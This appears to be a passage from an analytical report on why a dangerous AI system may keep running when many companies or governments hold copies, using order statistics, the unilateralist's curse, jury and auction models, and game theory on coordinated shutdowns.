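The bell curve is convenient, but it makes extreme values very rare. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calculates that e(N) is only about 6.45 for ten billion draws. If ten billion people, more than the world's population, each had a copy of the system, the expected highest threshold in the illustration would be 36%. It is hard to believe that none of them would keep the system running at a risk of 50%.

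Some distributions have heavier tails than the bell curve, so very high values, though still unusual, are much more common. One example is a power law in which the chance of a threshold above x% is (7.29/x)^3.69, for any x above 7.29. It has the same mean (10%) and spread (4 points) as the bell curve in the illustration. About one actor in 185 has a threshold above 30% under this power law, compared with about one in 3.5 million under the bell curve.

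For five actors, the power law gives an expected highest threshold of about 14%, slightly lower than under the bell curve, because most actors have thresholds between 7% and 10%. For larger groups it gives a higher figure than the bell curve, about 21% compared with 17.5% for twenty actors and about 32% compared with 20% for a hundred. Each doubling of a large group adds about one percentage point under the bell curve but raises the figure by about a fifth under this power law.

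The number of actors therefore matters far more if thresholds have a heavy tail. It is hard to tell from a handful of actors whether the tail is heavy, because the two curves give nearly the same answer for a group of five. The answers differ noticeably only when the group grows, for instance after a company publishes its model's weights.

Some actors might not stop at any level of risk. If a fraction q of possible actors would never stop, the chance that a group of N independent actors includes at least one of them is

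1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Share who never stop (q) | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each actor independently has a probability q = 1% of being unwilling to shut the system down whatever the evidence, the chance that at least one actor is unwilling passes one half at 69 actors. Once such an actor has a copy, the system keeps running however strong the evidence of danger becomes.

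In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the most extreme people of this kind, who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He suggests that however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating an action is, some small fraction of people would choose it. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions or curiosity about what would happen. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would then probably each destroy a city, even though almost everyone would be horrified at the idea.

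Bostrom also explains why the danger from a given fraction of willing actors depends on how many actors there are. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, it isn't very alarming that a handful of actors have the ability. By the formula, the chance that at least one would launch a strike is one in 100,000 with ten actors and 63% with a million.

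With only a few powerful actors, he worries more about incentives, because money or fear of a rival can lead ordinary people to act destructively. The same distinction applies to closed and open models. A few companies with closed models are unlikely to include anyone who wants a catastrophe, but any of them may have a strong commercial reason to continue. An open model has so many holders that some are likely to have even very rare motives. Kimi K3 had eleven listed commercial hosts. If 1% of holders would never stop running the model, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the eleven is such a holder. If there are also 500 private copies, each under separate control, the chance is over 99%.

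The fraction q includes apocalyptic actors, but also actors that don't believe in the danger or have lost track of a server on which a copy is still running. The result also depends on the independence assumption. If refusals have a common cause, such as a political movement that regards all warnings about AI as a trick, they come in clusters, and a group is more likely to contain none than the formula implies.

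### Whose caution makes a difference

The formulas also help in deciding whom to persuade. *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) lists the average value of each rank, from highest draw to lowest, for groups of up to twenty. If thresholds have a mean of 10% and a spread of 4 points, the expected thresholds of five actors are 5.3%, 8.0%, 10.0%, 12.0% and 14.7%.

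As in the opening example, the outcome stays the same if the four most cautious actors halve their thresholds, even though the average threshold falls from 10% to about 6.5% and an industry survey would show a large improvement.

Suppose instead that the least cautious actor loses its copy and nobody else acquires one. The next least cautious actor, with an expected threshold of 12.0%, then decides whether the system keeps running. This lowers the deciding threshold by 0.67 of the spread, or 2.7 percentage points. Removing one of the five actors at random lowers it by only about half a point on average, because four times out of five the actor removed is not the least cautious.

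Removing the least cautious actors, rather than actors chosen at random, makes more difference in larger groups. Among twenty actors, the expected highest threshold is 17.5%. Removing the two least cautious lowers it to about 14.5%, while removing fifteen at random lowers it to 14.7%.

Removing the least cautious actor helps even more if thresholds have a heavy tail. Under the power law above, it lowers the expected deciding threshold by 27%, however many actors there are. With twenty actors, the expected threshold falls from about 21% to about 15%, a drop of more than 5 percentage points, compared with less than 2 under the bell curve.

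All this depends on knowing who the least cautious actor is. A government that shuts down the wrong company may gain nothing. Public statements don't reliably identify the least cautious actor, since a company that constantly talks about danger may still have a higher threshold than one that never mentions it.

### How far real actors differ

Real actors can differ in how strongly they believe the system is dangerous, how much danger they will tolerate and what they gain by keeping it running. People often mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

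The three differences tend to multiply rather than add. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical actor would stop when an outside assessor puts the risk at 3%. A bolder actor believes the risk is half what the assessor says, gains twice as much by continuing and gives half as much weight to the loss. By the threshold formula G/(G + L), where G is the gain from continuing and L the loss from a catastrophe, it stops only when the assessor's figure reaches about 22%. A more careful actor, which differs from the typical one by the same factors in the other direction, stops at about 0.4%. The bolder actor's stopping point is 19 percentage points above the typical one, while the more careful actor's is less than 3 points below it. This is a reason to expect the distribution of stopping points to have a long upper tail rather than form a symmetrical bell curve.

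#### Heads of companies and governments

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about the game theory of AI development, collects statements about the danger from several people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind dislike giving a number, but Altman has said the chance is "not zero", and Hassabis has said it is definitely above zero and probably not negligible. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, though the post expresses uncertainty about what to make of that.

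These statements do not establish anyone's stopping threshold. They concern the danger from AI in general, mostly from systems more capable than today's, whereas a stopping threshold concerns one particular system. An estimate of "not zero" is also compatible with almost any number. Somebody who puts the overall danger at 10% and keeps running an AI company may have a high tolerance for risk, but may also think that the company's current models are safe or that stopping alone would not remove the danger.

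Signatures are not much better. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Musk had signed an open letter two months earlier asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. An analyst would therefore place Musk among the less worried of these men based on the statement, but among the more worried based on the letter.

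What an actor gains by continuing may be easier to observe, because spending leaves records. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. A company that has committed so much money gives up a great deal if it stops, whatever its managers think of the danger.

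Whether a country is ahead or behind also affects when it pauses, so two governments with identical beliefs can have quite different thresholds. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Even when the other country pauses, the leader and the trailing country switch from racing to pausing at different levels of perceived harm. In one region of the model, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the trailing country races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The model's parameters are assumptions, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the difference in thresholds is between the United States and China.

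There is some evidence that actors also differ in how much of the loss would fall on them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. For most risks, the typical rating was 4 or 5 for users and the public, 3 or 4 for developers, and 2 for companies that provide computing power and data. A host that expects to escape most of the damage has less reason to stop. However, the experts thought these companies were more exposed to risks from weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities, which are the risks most likely to call for a shutdown.

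#### Surveys of experts

There is much more evidence about what experts believe, and they disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the measure, saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. They add that median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, their average estimate was 21.5% if companies and governments took no new measures and 12% if they took practical,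 affordable ones.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the experts differed. The 95% confidence interval for the average of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of respondents gives the standard deviation of their answers. About 120 experts listed dangerous capabilities among their subjects, so the standard deviation is around 25 points. This is larger than the average, and nobody can answer below zero, so there must be many low answers and a long tail of high ones. The same calculation for weapons and cyberattacks, with 84 experts, gives nearly 30 points.

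The experts had three rounds to learn from one another, but they still disagreed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. The organisations that run a dangerous system are therefore unlikely to agree on the risk after a meeting or two.

Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on who counts as an expert. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million, which explains some of the gap. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. An actor that trusts the forecasters will therefore keep a system running long after an actor that trusts the specialists has switched it off.

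#### Why these surveys do not measure the people who decide

The standard deviation of 25 points measures how much the experts differed on how likely a catastrophe was. It can't be used as σ in the formula, because σ measures how much actors differ in the probability at which they would stop. Someone who answered 2% may have a threshold of 1% or of 40%.

Few of the Delphi study's participants would have any say in a shutdown. Of those who gave their type of employer, 9 (4%) worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, 12 (5%) for governments, and nearly half at universities. Four fifths of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe and only 8% from Asia, although Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open models. People could also nominate themselves, which probably attracted those who were already worried.

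A different kind of selection affects who gets to decide. Someone who would stop at a 1% risk is less likely to found an AI company than someone who would stop at 20%, and less likely to keep the job when investors want growth. Suppose, as an extreme illustration, that the risk at which people would stop averages 10% in the general population, with a spread of 4 points, and that only people above that average end up in charge. Their thresholds would then average 13.2%, with a spread of 2.4 points. Using a survey of the general population to estimate these thresholds would overstate both how cautious the people in charge are on average and how much they differ from one another.

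A better survey would ask the people able to order a shutdown how high the estimated risk would have to be before they ordered one, and whose estimate they would use. Their answers might not be honest, since a low threshold sounds responsible and is easy to announce, but they would still be closer to the right quantity than another poll of researchers.

### How uncertain the spread is

None of this evidence measures the spread of the deciders' thresholds, and anything from 1 or 2 percentage points to well over 10 seems possible. Even perfect information about the present actors would leave a good deal of doubt. If five organisations revealed their true thresholds, these might average 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Assuming the five were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in the wider population would run from 2.4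 to 11.5 points.

We can read off the highest threshold among those five actors, so the uncertainty matters only when others may acquire the system. If we treat the average of 10% as exact, the expected highest threshold among twenty actors from that population is 14.5% at the low end of the interval and 31.5% at the high end. It could be higher still if the distribution of thresholds has a heavy tail.

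By comparison, counting five actors when there are really twenty changes the result by less than 3 points at a spread of 4. For a closed model with a few known holders, finding out when the least cautious one would stop is therefore more useful than perfecting the list of holders. Once the weights are open, nobody can question every holder, and the number of copies becomes the main concern.

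## Allowing for honest errors of judgement

So far the actors have agreed on the risk and differed only in how much they would tolerate. Even if they tolerate the same risk, honest mistakes can keep a dangerous system running. Suppose, with invented figures, that five actors would each switch the system off at a risk above 10%, and that the true risk is 12%. Each actor estimates the risk independently, with a random error whose standard deviation is 4 percentage points. Each has a 69% chance of estimating the risk at above 10% and stopping, but the chance that all five do so is only 16%. The system keeps running the other 84% of the time, though all five would have switched it off if they had known the true risk.

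Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless. It is a case of the unilateralist's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues give a simple model of how the curse worsens as the number of actors increases.

### The chance that somebody gets it wrong

In the model, any of N actors can carry out an initiative alone. Its true value to everyone is V, which may be positive or negative and does not depend on who carries it out. In a shutdown, the initiative is keeping the system running, so V is negative if the world would be better off with the system switched off. All the actors want what is best for everyone, but each sees only V + d, where d is a random error unrelated to the other actors' errors. An actor keeps the system running if V + d is above zero.

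When V is negative, an actor makes the wrong choice only if its error is larger than −V. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is below x. One actor then judges correctly with probability F(−V), and all N do so with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one actor wrongly keeps the system running is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors follow the standard bell curve, one unit of V equals one standard deviation of the error. At V = −1, F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor gets it wrong 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of four actors gets it wrong is 1 − 0.841⁴, or 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues round to just over half. With five actors, the chance is 57.8%.

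| True value of keeping the system running | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% |

The opposite mistake almost disappears. If V is +0.5, so that the system does a little more good than harm, the chance that all five actors wrongly switch it off is 0.3%. No single actor leans towards running the system, since each is as likely to overestimate V as to underestimate it. The group leans that way because a shutdown needs everyone. (If any one actor could stop the system for all, the group would lean towards stopping.)

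Because a shutdown has to last, actors also have repeated chances to make the mistake. If a single actor reconsidered every month at V = −1, with an independent error each time, it would have an 87% chance of wrongly running the system at least once in a year. Real errors tend to persist from month to month, which would lower the figure.

### Auctions and juries

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $100 million, and their estimates of its value are right on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest of the five estimates averages about $112 million, so if every company bids its estimate, the winner usually pays too much.

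People do fall for the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the average bids from an experiment that the economists Holt and Sherman published in 1994. Bidders exposed to the curse offered 3.78 on average, but would have offered about 3.00 if they had allowed for it. In a version without the curse, they offered 2.03 on average, close to the theoretical optimum of 2.00. So the overbidding in the first version does not seem to come from a general taste for high bids.

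A company that overpays for an oil field bears most of the loss itself and will probably be more careful next time. But if an actor wrongly keeps a dangerous AI system running, most of the loss falls on others, and after a catastrophe the actor may not get another chance to be more careful.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. At V = −1, a majority of five actors wrongly favours running the system only 3.1% of the time, and the average of their estimates is wrong only 1.3% of the time. The most optimistic of the five estimates, however, is wrong 57.8% of the time. Adding actors makes the majority and the average more reliable, but makes the most optimistic estimate less reliable.

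Both results depend on the actors' errors being independent of each other. If all the actors rely on one faulty safety test, they will all make the same mistake. Voting won't correct that mistake, nor will adding actors make it much more likely.

### Ways to lift the curse

One remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. In the opening example, if the five averaged their estimates and all acted on the result, they would switch the system off 87% of the time instead of 16%. Jury theory offers some support for this. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* shows that when jurors can communicate even a little, honest voting can be each juror's best strategy under fairly general conditions. Requiring unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

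Actors can't always share information, though. Bostrom and colleagues point out that they may be unable to identify one another, as is normal once a model's weights are public. The information may also be dangerous. The best way for a laboratory to convince a doubtful rival that a model helps people make pathogens would be to show what the model produced, but the laboratory should not share that output. People also often still disagree after a thorough briefing.

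An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders "shade" their bids, offering less than they think an object is worth because they know that winning is a sign of having overestimated it. Similarly, an actor can require V to look better than zero by some margin T before it keeps the system running. The best margin is the one that maximises the average of

V × [1 − F(T − V)^N]

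over all the values V might have. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for the case where V itself follows a standard bell curve around zero. A single actor needs no margin, two actors should each use 0.54, and four should each use 1.

Suppose one of four actors sees a value of exactly 1. Considered alone, this reading suggests a true value of about 0.5, because extreme readings are usually partly error. But the actor's choice matters only if the other three have all seen values below 1, and allowing for that lowers the best estimate to zero. If each actor keeps the system running only when its reading is above 1, instead of above 0, the chance that at least one wrongly keeps it running at V = −1 falls from 50% to 9%. However, at V = +1 the four then wrongly shut down a beneficial system about 6% of the time, which almost never happens with the lower threshold.

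The calculation requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be, and whether they are all using the same margin. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this well, so they also propose that actors keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do.

Almost any rule for deferring to others would help. If only the tallest person able to act were allowed to decide, the chance of a wrong decision at V = −1 would be 15.9% however many others there were. More realistic rules are to obey existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, to act only if one believes a majority would approve. American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference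 of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the research.

It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to run the system take part, the vote leaves out organisations that could have built one but judged it too dangerous. The remaining voters are more optimistic than the full group that originally faced the choice. Bostrom and colleagues also consider an actor that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding this actor seems fair, because the others are giving up some freedom to decide and it is not, but excluding it would not stop it from going ahead.

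### Actors who allow for one another

The 58% figure for five actors assumes that each acts on its own estimate without considering what the others know. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that fully rational actors would not do this, but people who cite the curse often leave that out. The reasoning comes from the jury model in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). A jury that must be unanimous to convict resembles a group of actors that must all stop running a system before it is off. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to shutting down a beneficial system, and acquitting a guilty one corresponds to leaving a harmful system running.

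The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies a model to the unilateralist's curse, and one of its examples has 15 actors. Suppose the system is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and stopping a beneficial system is as bad as running a harmful one. Each actor forms an impression that is right 75% of the time. If every actor with a favourable impression keeps the system running, a harmful system continues with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%.

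Suppose an actor has a favourable impression and expects the others to follow theirs. Its choice matters only if the other 14 all stop, because any one of them can keep the system running. If they all stopped, there would be 14 unfavourable impressions against its own favourable one. Each favourable impression multiplies the odds that the system is beneficial by 3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 3, so the odds against the system being beneficial would be about 1.6 million to one, and the actor should stop too.

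But if everyone reasons this way, all 15 stop whatever they have seen. Their stopping then reveals nothing, and an actor with a favourable impression should trust it and continue. The stable outcome lies between these two. In game theory it is a Nash equilibrium, in which no actor can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Here an actor with an unfavourable impression always stops, and one with a favourable impression continues with some probability s. For both choices to be equally good for the favourable actor, s must satisfy

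3 × [(1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s)]¹⁴ = 1.

The 3 comes from the actor's own impression. The fraction compares how likely another actor is to stop when the system is beneficial and when it is harmful. The solution is s = 0.1455, so each actor with a favourable impression continues about 15% of the time. A harmful system then keeps running with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25s)¹⁵, about 43%, and a beneficial one shuts down with probability (1 − 0.75s)¹⁵, about 18%.

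| How the 15 actors decide | Harmful system keeps running | Beneficial system shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 98.7% | under 0.1% |
| Each allows for the others | 43% | 18% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors therefore do far better than naive ones, but a harmful system still has a 43% chance of staying on. On average they do worse than a single actor picked by lot, and much worse than a majority. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that the best rule identical actors can share without communicating is always an equilibrium, so no actor can improve the result by changing only its own rule. He added that giving the actors different roles might work better. The table supports this, since letting one actor decide gives that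 actor a different role from the other 14.

The number of actors also matters much less when they allow for one another. A harmful system keeps running 44% of the time with two such actors, and about 42% of the time however large the group becomes. Wrongful shutdowns rise from 6% with two actors to about 19% in very large groups. Feddersen and Pesendorfer pointed out the same pattern in juries, where the risk of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the number of jurors.

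Equal costs are a poor assumption for a system that might cause a catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the costs of error for a proposed treaty to halt the most advanced AI work. Wrongly continuing could lead to human extinction, while a country that wrongly halts loses economic, military, scientific and medical benefits. (It may also fall behind countries that do not sign, but that is a loss to one country rather than to everyone, so it has no place in a model where all the actors want the same thing.)

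If wrongly continuing is twice as bad as wrongly stopping, the 15 actors leave a harmful system running only 19% of the time, but they shut down a beneficial one 52% of the time. If wrongly continuing is more than three times as bad, an impression that is right 75% of the time no longer justifies continuing, and they all stop. This result depends on the evidence being weak. An actor that believes its favourable evidence is 99% reliable, and does not consider what the others know, will continue even if the mistake would be fifty times as bad.

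### How well people make this inference

Which figure is nearer the truth, 98.7% or 43%, depends on whether real decision-makers think about the case in which their choice matters. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, tested this with a voting game. A computer drew a ball from a jar of red and blue balls, and a participant voted on its colour alongside two programmed voters that could see it. The participant won $2 if the majority was right. Participants knew that the programmed voters always voted red for a red ball and sometimes voted red for a blue one. The participant's vote decided the majority only when the programmed voters disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so the right choice was always to vote blue.

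After several rounds without feedback, 79% of participants still had not worked this out, and half failed even with detailed feedback. Among other participants, who saw the programmed votes before casting their own, only 22% failed. When those who succeeded then played the original game, where they had to imagine a situation and learn from how others would have voted in it, 79% failed.

Experiments with juries support the theory better, but only partly. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* finds that jurors do sometimes vote against their own evidence for strategic reasons, though generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants when they needed unanimity than when they needed a majority, the opposite of the prediction. *Rational Unilateralists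 Aren’t So Cursed* also cites a study of US federal auctions in which companies allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But those companies bid often and could see what they had bought. An AI company has little practice at deciding whether to shut down a potentially catastrophic system, so it is probably more like the participants in the voting game.

This makes it useful for actors that stop to say so publicly and give their reasons. The last actor still running the system can then see that everybody else has judged it too dangerous, instead of having to imagine it. But it should not treat every stop as a separate judgement. If each actor's impression is 75% accurate, then once two actors have stopped on their own evidence, a third should stop even if its own impression is favourable. Stops after the first two therefore add no information, and fourteen stops may represent only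 two independent judgements.

### When acting alone turned out well

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that acting alone does more good than harm in most fields. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The essay also points out that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, and it favors arguments about specific harms over a general rule of deference.

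Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that universal deference would have made history better. In a 2013 version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas even called it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If so, removing the curse while the pressure to conform remains could make matters worse. In the 2013 version, they add that humanity may have been lucky. If the many lone ventures in science were in effect one large bet on innovation, a long run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems.

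The model applies only where people want the same outcome but may misjudge the facts, so several of the famous cases do not test it. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, and the Nazis did not share Schindler's. One commenter on the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Semmelweis and his colleagues presumably did want the same outcome. His lone initiative was also easy to check and reverse, since a hospital could count its deaths and return to its old habits if the number did not fall.

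In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants became the country's most reviled pest. Keeping a dangerous AI system running is more like releasing rabbits than washing hands, at least if the harm spreads quickly. A good record of lone action also can't rule out a disaster that would end the record. For example, if 99 out of 100 lone actions each do 1 unit of good and the last does 1,000 units of harm, anyone looking back before the disaster sees only successes.

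The essay is right that the curse alone cannot justify shutting a system down. That still requires evidence that the particular system is dangerous. But the idea that conformity discourages lone action doesn't fit AI companies well, because investors and competitors push them to continue.

### Restraint by institutions

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks society often limits the problem without anyone having to reason about it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing, even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because later stages exist to catch such mistakes. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people think worthless will probably fail, but society gains from having many people try. A city that could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates would probably not do so if the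 rest of the world objected.

Armstrong makes exceptions for extreme but improbable harms, for poorly regulated fields, and for new technologies, where institutions have had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes. He wrote that future AI would fall under all three exceptions, though the AI of 2016 did not.

Ten years later, institutions do restrain some AI systems. When Anthropic shut down two models under the US export controls of June 2026, it complied with the order while disputing the evidence, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But the order worked because one company controlled the models. National laws can also recreate the curse among governments, because if each decides for itself whether a system may run, the most optimistic one decides for the world.

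### Telling an error from a difference in values

The remedies for honest error do little about an actor that understands the danger and continues anyway. The actors can find out which kind of disagreement they face by sharing their evidence and seeing whether the disagreement narrows. Each should first privately state its estimate of the risk and the level of risk at which it would stop. They then exchange test results and reasons, and state both figures again.

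Suppose five actors initially estimate the risk at 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 20%, and after they share evidence, all five estimates fall between 11% and 13%. Most of their disagreement was due to error. If they all now stop running the system, the problem is solved. If one continues, it is more willing to take the risk or has more to gain, and another briefing probably won't change its decision.

If the estimates stay far apart, the cause is harder to identify. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. Real actors start from different beliefs and reason imperfectly, so they may disagree for years even if they want the same things. The experts in the Delphi study still differed widely after three rounds of discussion. An actor may also have evidence it cannot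 share, or report a low estimate because it wants to keep the system running.

Asking an actor "If you believed the risk was 20%, would you stop?" can help to separate these cases. An actor that says no has a high threshold for stopping, whatever it thinks of the evidence. If it says yes, others can ask it to name, before the next test, a result that would raise its estimate to 20%. If the test produces that result and the actor changes its standard instead of stopping, honest error becomes a much less likely explanation.

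*Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, by Esponda and Vespa, found that many apparent errors came from the way a problem was presented. People chose differently when the researchers drew their attention to the cases in which their action mattered. So it is also worth asking an actor what it would do if everyone else had seen the same evidence and stopped. An actor that has merely overlooked what the others know may change its mind.

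Some actors will answer that the system is safe in their hands but not in anyone else's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes leading AI developers who each hurry to be first because they consider their rivals less careful. Bostrom and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because it assumes that V is the same whoever acts. Sharing evidence about the system will not settle this dispute, because the actors disagree about one another. They would have to compare their security, safeguards and records of past accidents, and let outsiders check all three.

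## Predicting whether the other actors will also stop

So far this report has assumed that each actor's stopping threshold doesn't depend on what it expects its rivals to do. In practice, a company that expects its rivals to carry on may see no point in stopping. If it expects them all to stop, it may see a chance to end the danger by stopping too, or a chance to have the market to itself by continuing. Which it sees depends mainly on whether continuing alone would be profitable.

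### When nobody gains by continuing alone

The residents of Hirshleifer's island only want to stay dry. The equivalent in a shutdown is a group of actors who only want the danger to end and who lose something by keeping their copies of the system off. We can measure each actor's contribution by how long it keeps its copies off, because the shutdown lasts only until the first actor restarts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five actors each lose 1 for every month their own copy is off and gain 2 for every month all five copies are off. An actor that expects the first of the others to restart after three months will also keep its copy off for three. If it waited a fourth month, it would lose 1 and protect nobody, since the system would already be running elsewhere. If it restarted after two months, it would avoid losing 1 but give up a gain of 2, because its restart would end the shutdown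 a month early.

The same reasoning applies to shutdowns of any other length, from zero up to the longest that the least keen actor wants. If that actor's investors would lose patience after four months, no stable shutdown can last longer than four months, but it can be shorter if the actors expect one another to restart sooner.

The weakest-link rule makes cooperation easier than it is with an ordinary public good, where contributions add up, because no actor can gain by being the first to restart. Suppose instead that each copy switched off for a month gives every actor a benefit of 0.4, however many others are running. If all five actors stop, each gains 2 and gives up 1, as before. But an actor that restarts saves 1 and loses only 0.4, whatever the others do. All five therefore keep running, although all would be better off if they all stopped.

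The actors still have to trust one another. In the example, stopping for a month is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all four others will stop. If they decide independently, each must be at least 84% likely to stop. With nineteen others, each must be at least 96% likely to stop.

### When actors do not know one another's costs

Actors have more trouble trusting each other to stop when none of them knows what the others would lose by stopping. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) begins with two countries that want to keep a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons. The enemy will try the least guarded source, so the weaker effort determines how safe both countries are. Each country knows its own costs but not the other's.

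In their model, an actor with cost c per unit contributes g and receives v(G) − cg, where G is the smallest contribution and v(G) is its value. An extra unit raises G only if everyone else gives at least as much. In the best equilibrium, where actors with lower costs give more, contributions satisfy

v′(g) = c / H(c).

Here v′(g) is the value of one more unit and H(c) is the chance that all the other actors have costs below c. If everyone knew the costs, the actor with the highest cost would contribute until v′ equalled c. Dividing c by a probability makes the right-hand side larger, so the actor stops contributing sooner.

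The loss can be severe. In one version of the example, v(G) = G − G²/2, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a given actor's cost is below c is √c. With two actors, the formulas give an average level of 0.5 if costs are known and 0.33 if they are private. With three actors, the level is 0.4 if costs are known and zero if they are private. For an actor with cost c, the probability that both of the others have lower costs is √c × √c = c. The first unit therefore costs that actor c and brings an expected benefit of at most c, and every further unit brings less, so no actor has a reason to begin.

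Talking solves this problem only if the actors can describe their situations in enough detail. Barbieri and Malueg find that if each actor can only signal whether its situation is broadly favourable, they cannot all be honest in equilibrium. If they can state their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium and they do as well as if the costs had been public. The group then contributes the amount its highest-cost member wants, so a member that exaggerated its cost could only lower the group's contribution below the amount it wants itself. A company that says "we could stay off for four months" is therefore more useful to the others than one that says it is open to a pause. But honesty is an equilibrium in their model only because no actor wants the others to stop while it continues.

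### When continuing alone pays

The owner of the only running copy of a valuable system may win its rivals' customers or a military lead. Let W be an actor's gain from running alone if all goes well, D its loss from a catastrophe and p the probability of a catastrophe. If everyone stops, the actor gets 0. If it alone continues, it expects (1 − p)W − pD. The joint stop is stable only if this is negative for every actor, which means that

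p > W/(W + D).

This looks like the earlier formula for a stopping threshold, but W can be much larger than the actor's ordinary earnings, so the last actor still running can accept more risk because the others have stopped. By the earlier formula, an actor that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 9 and earns 1 while its rivals are also running has a threshold of 10%. If the rivals stopped and their customers moved to this actor, raising its earnings to 3, its threshold would rise to 25%.

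The next table shows three actors with different ratios of loss to gain. W is 1 for each, and the figures are again illustrations.

| D/W | Threshold | Expected gain from running alone at p = 15% | At p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| 9 | 10% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 25% | +0.4 | −0.2 |

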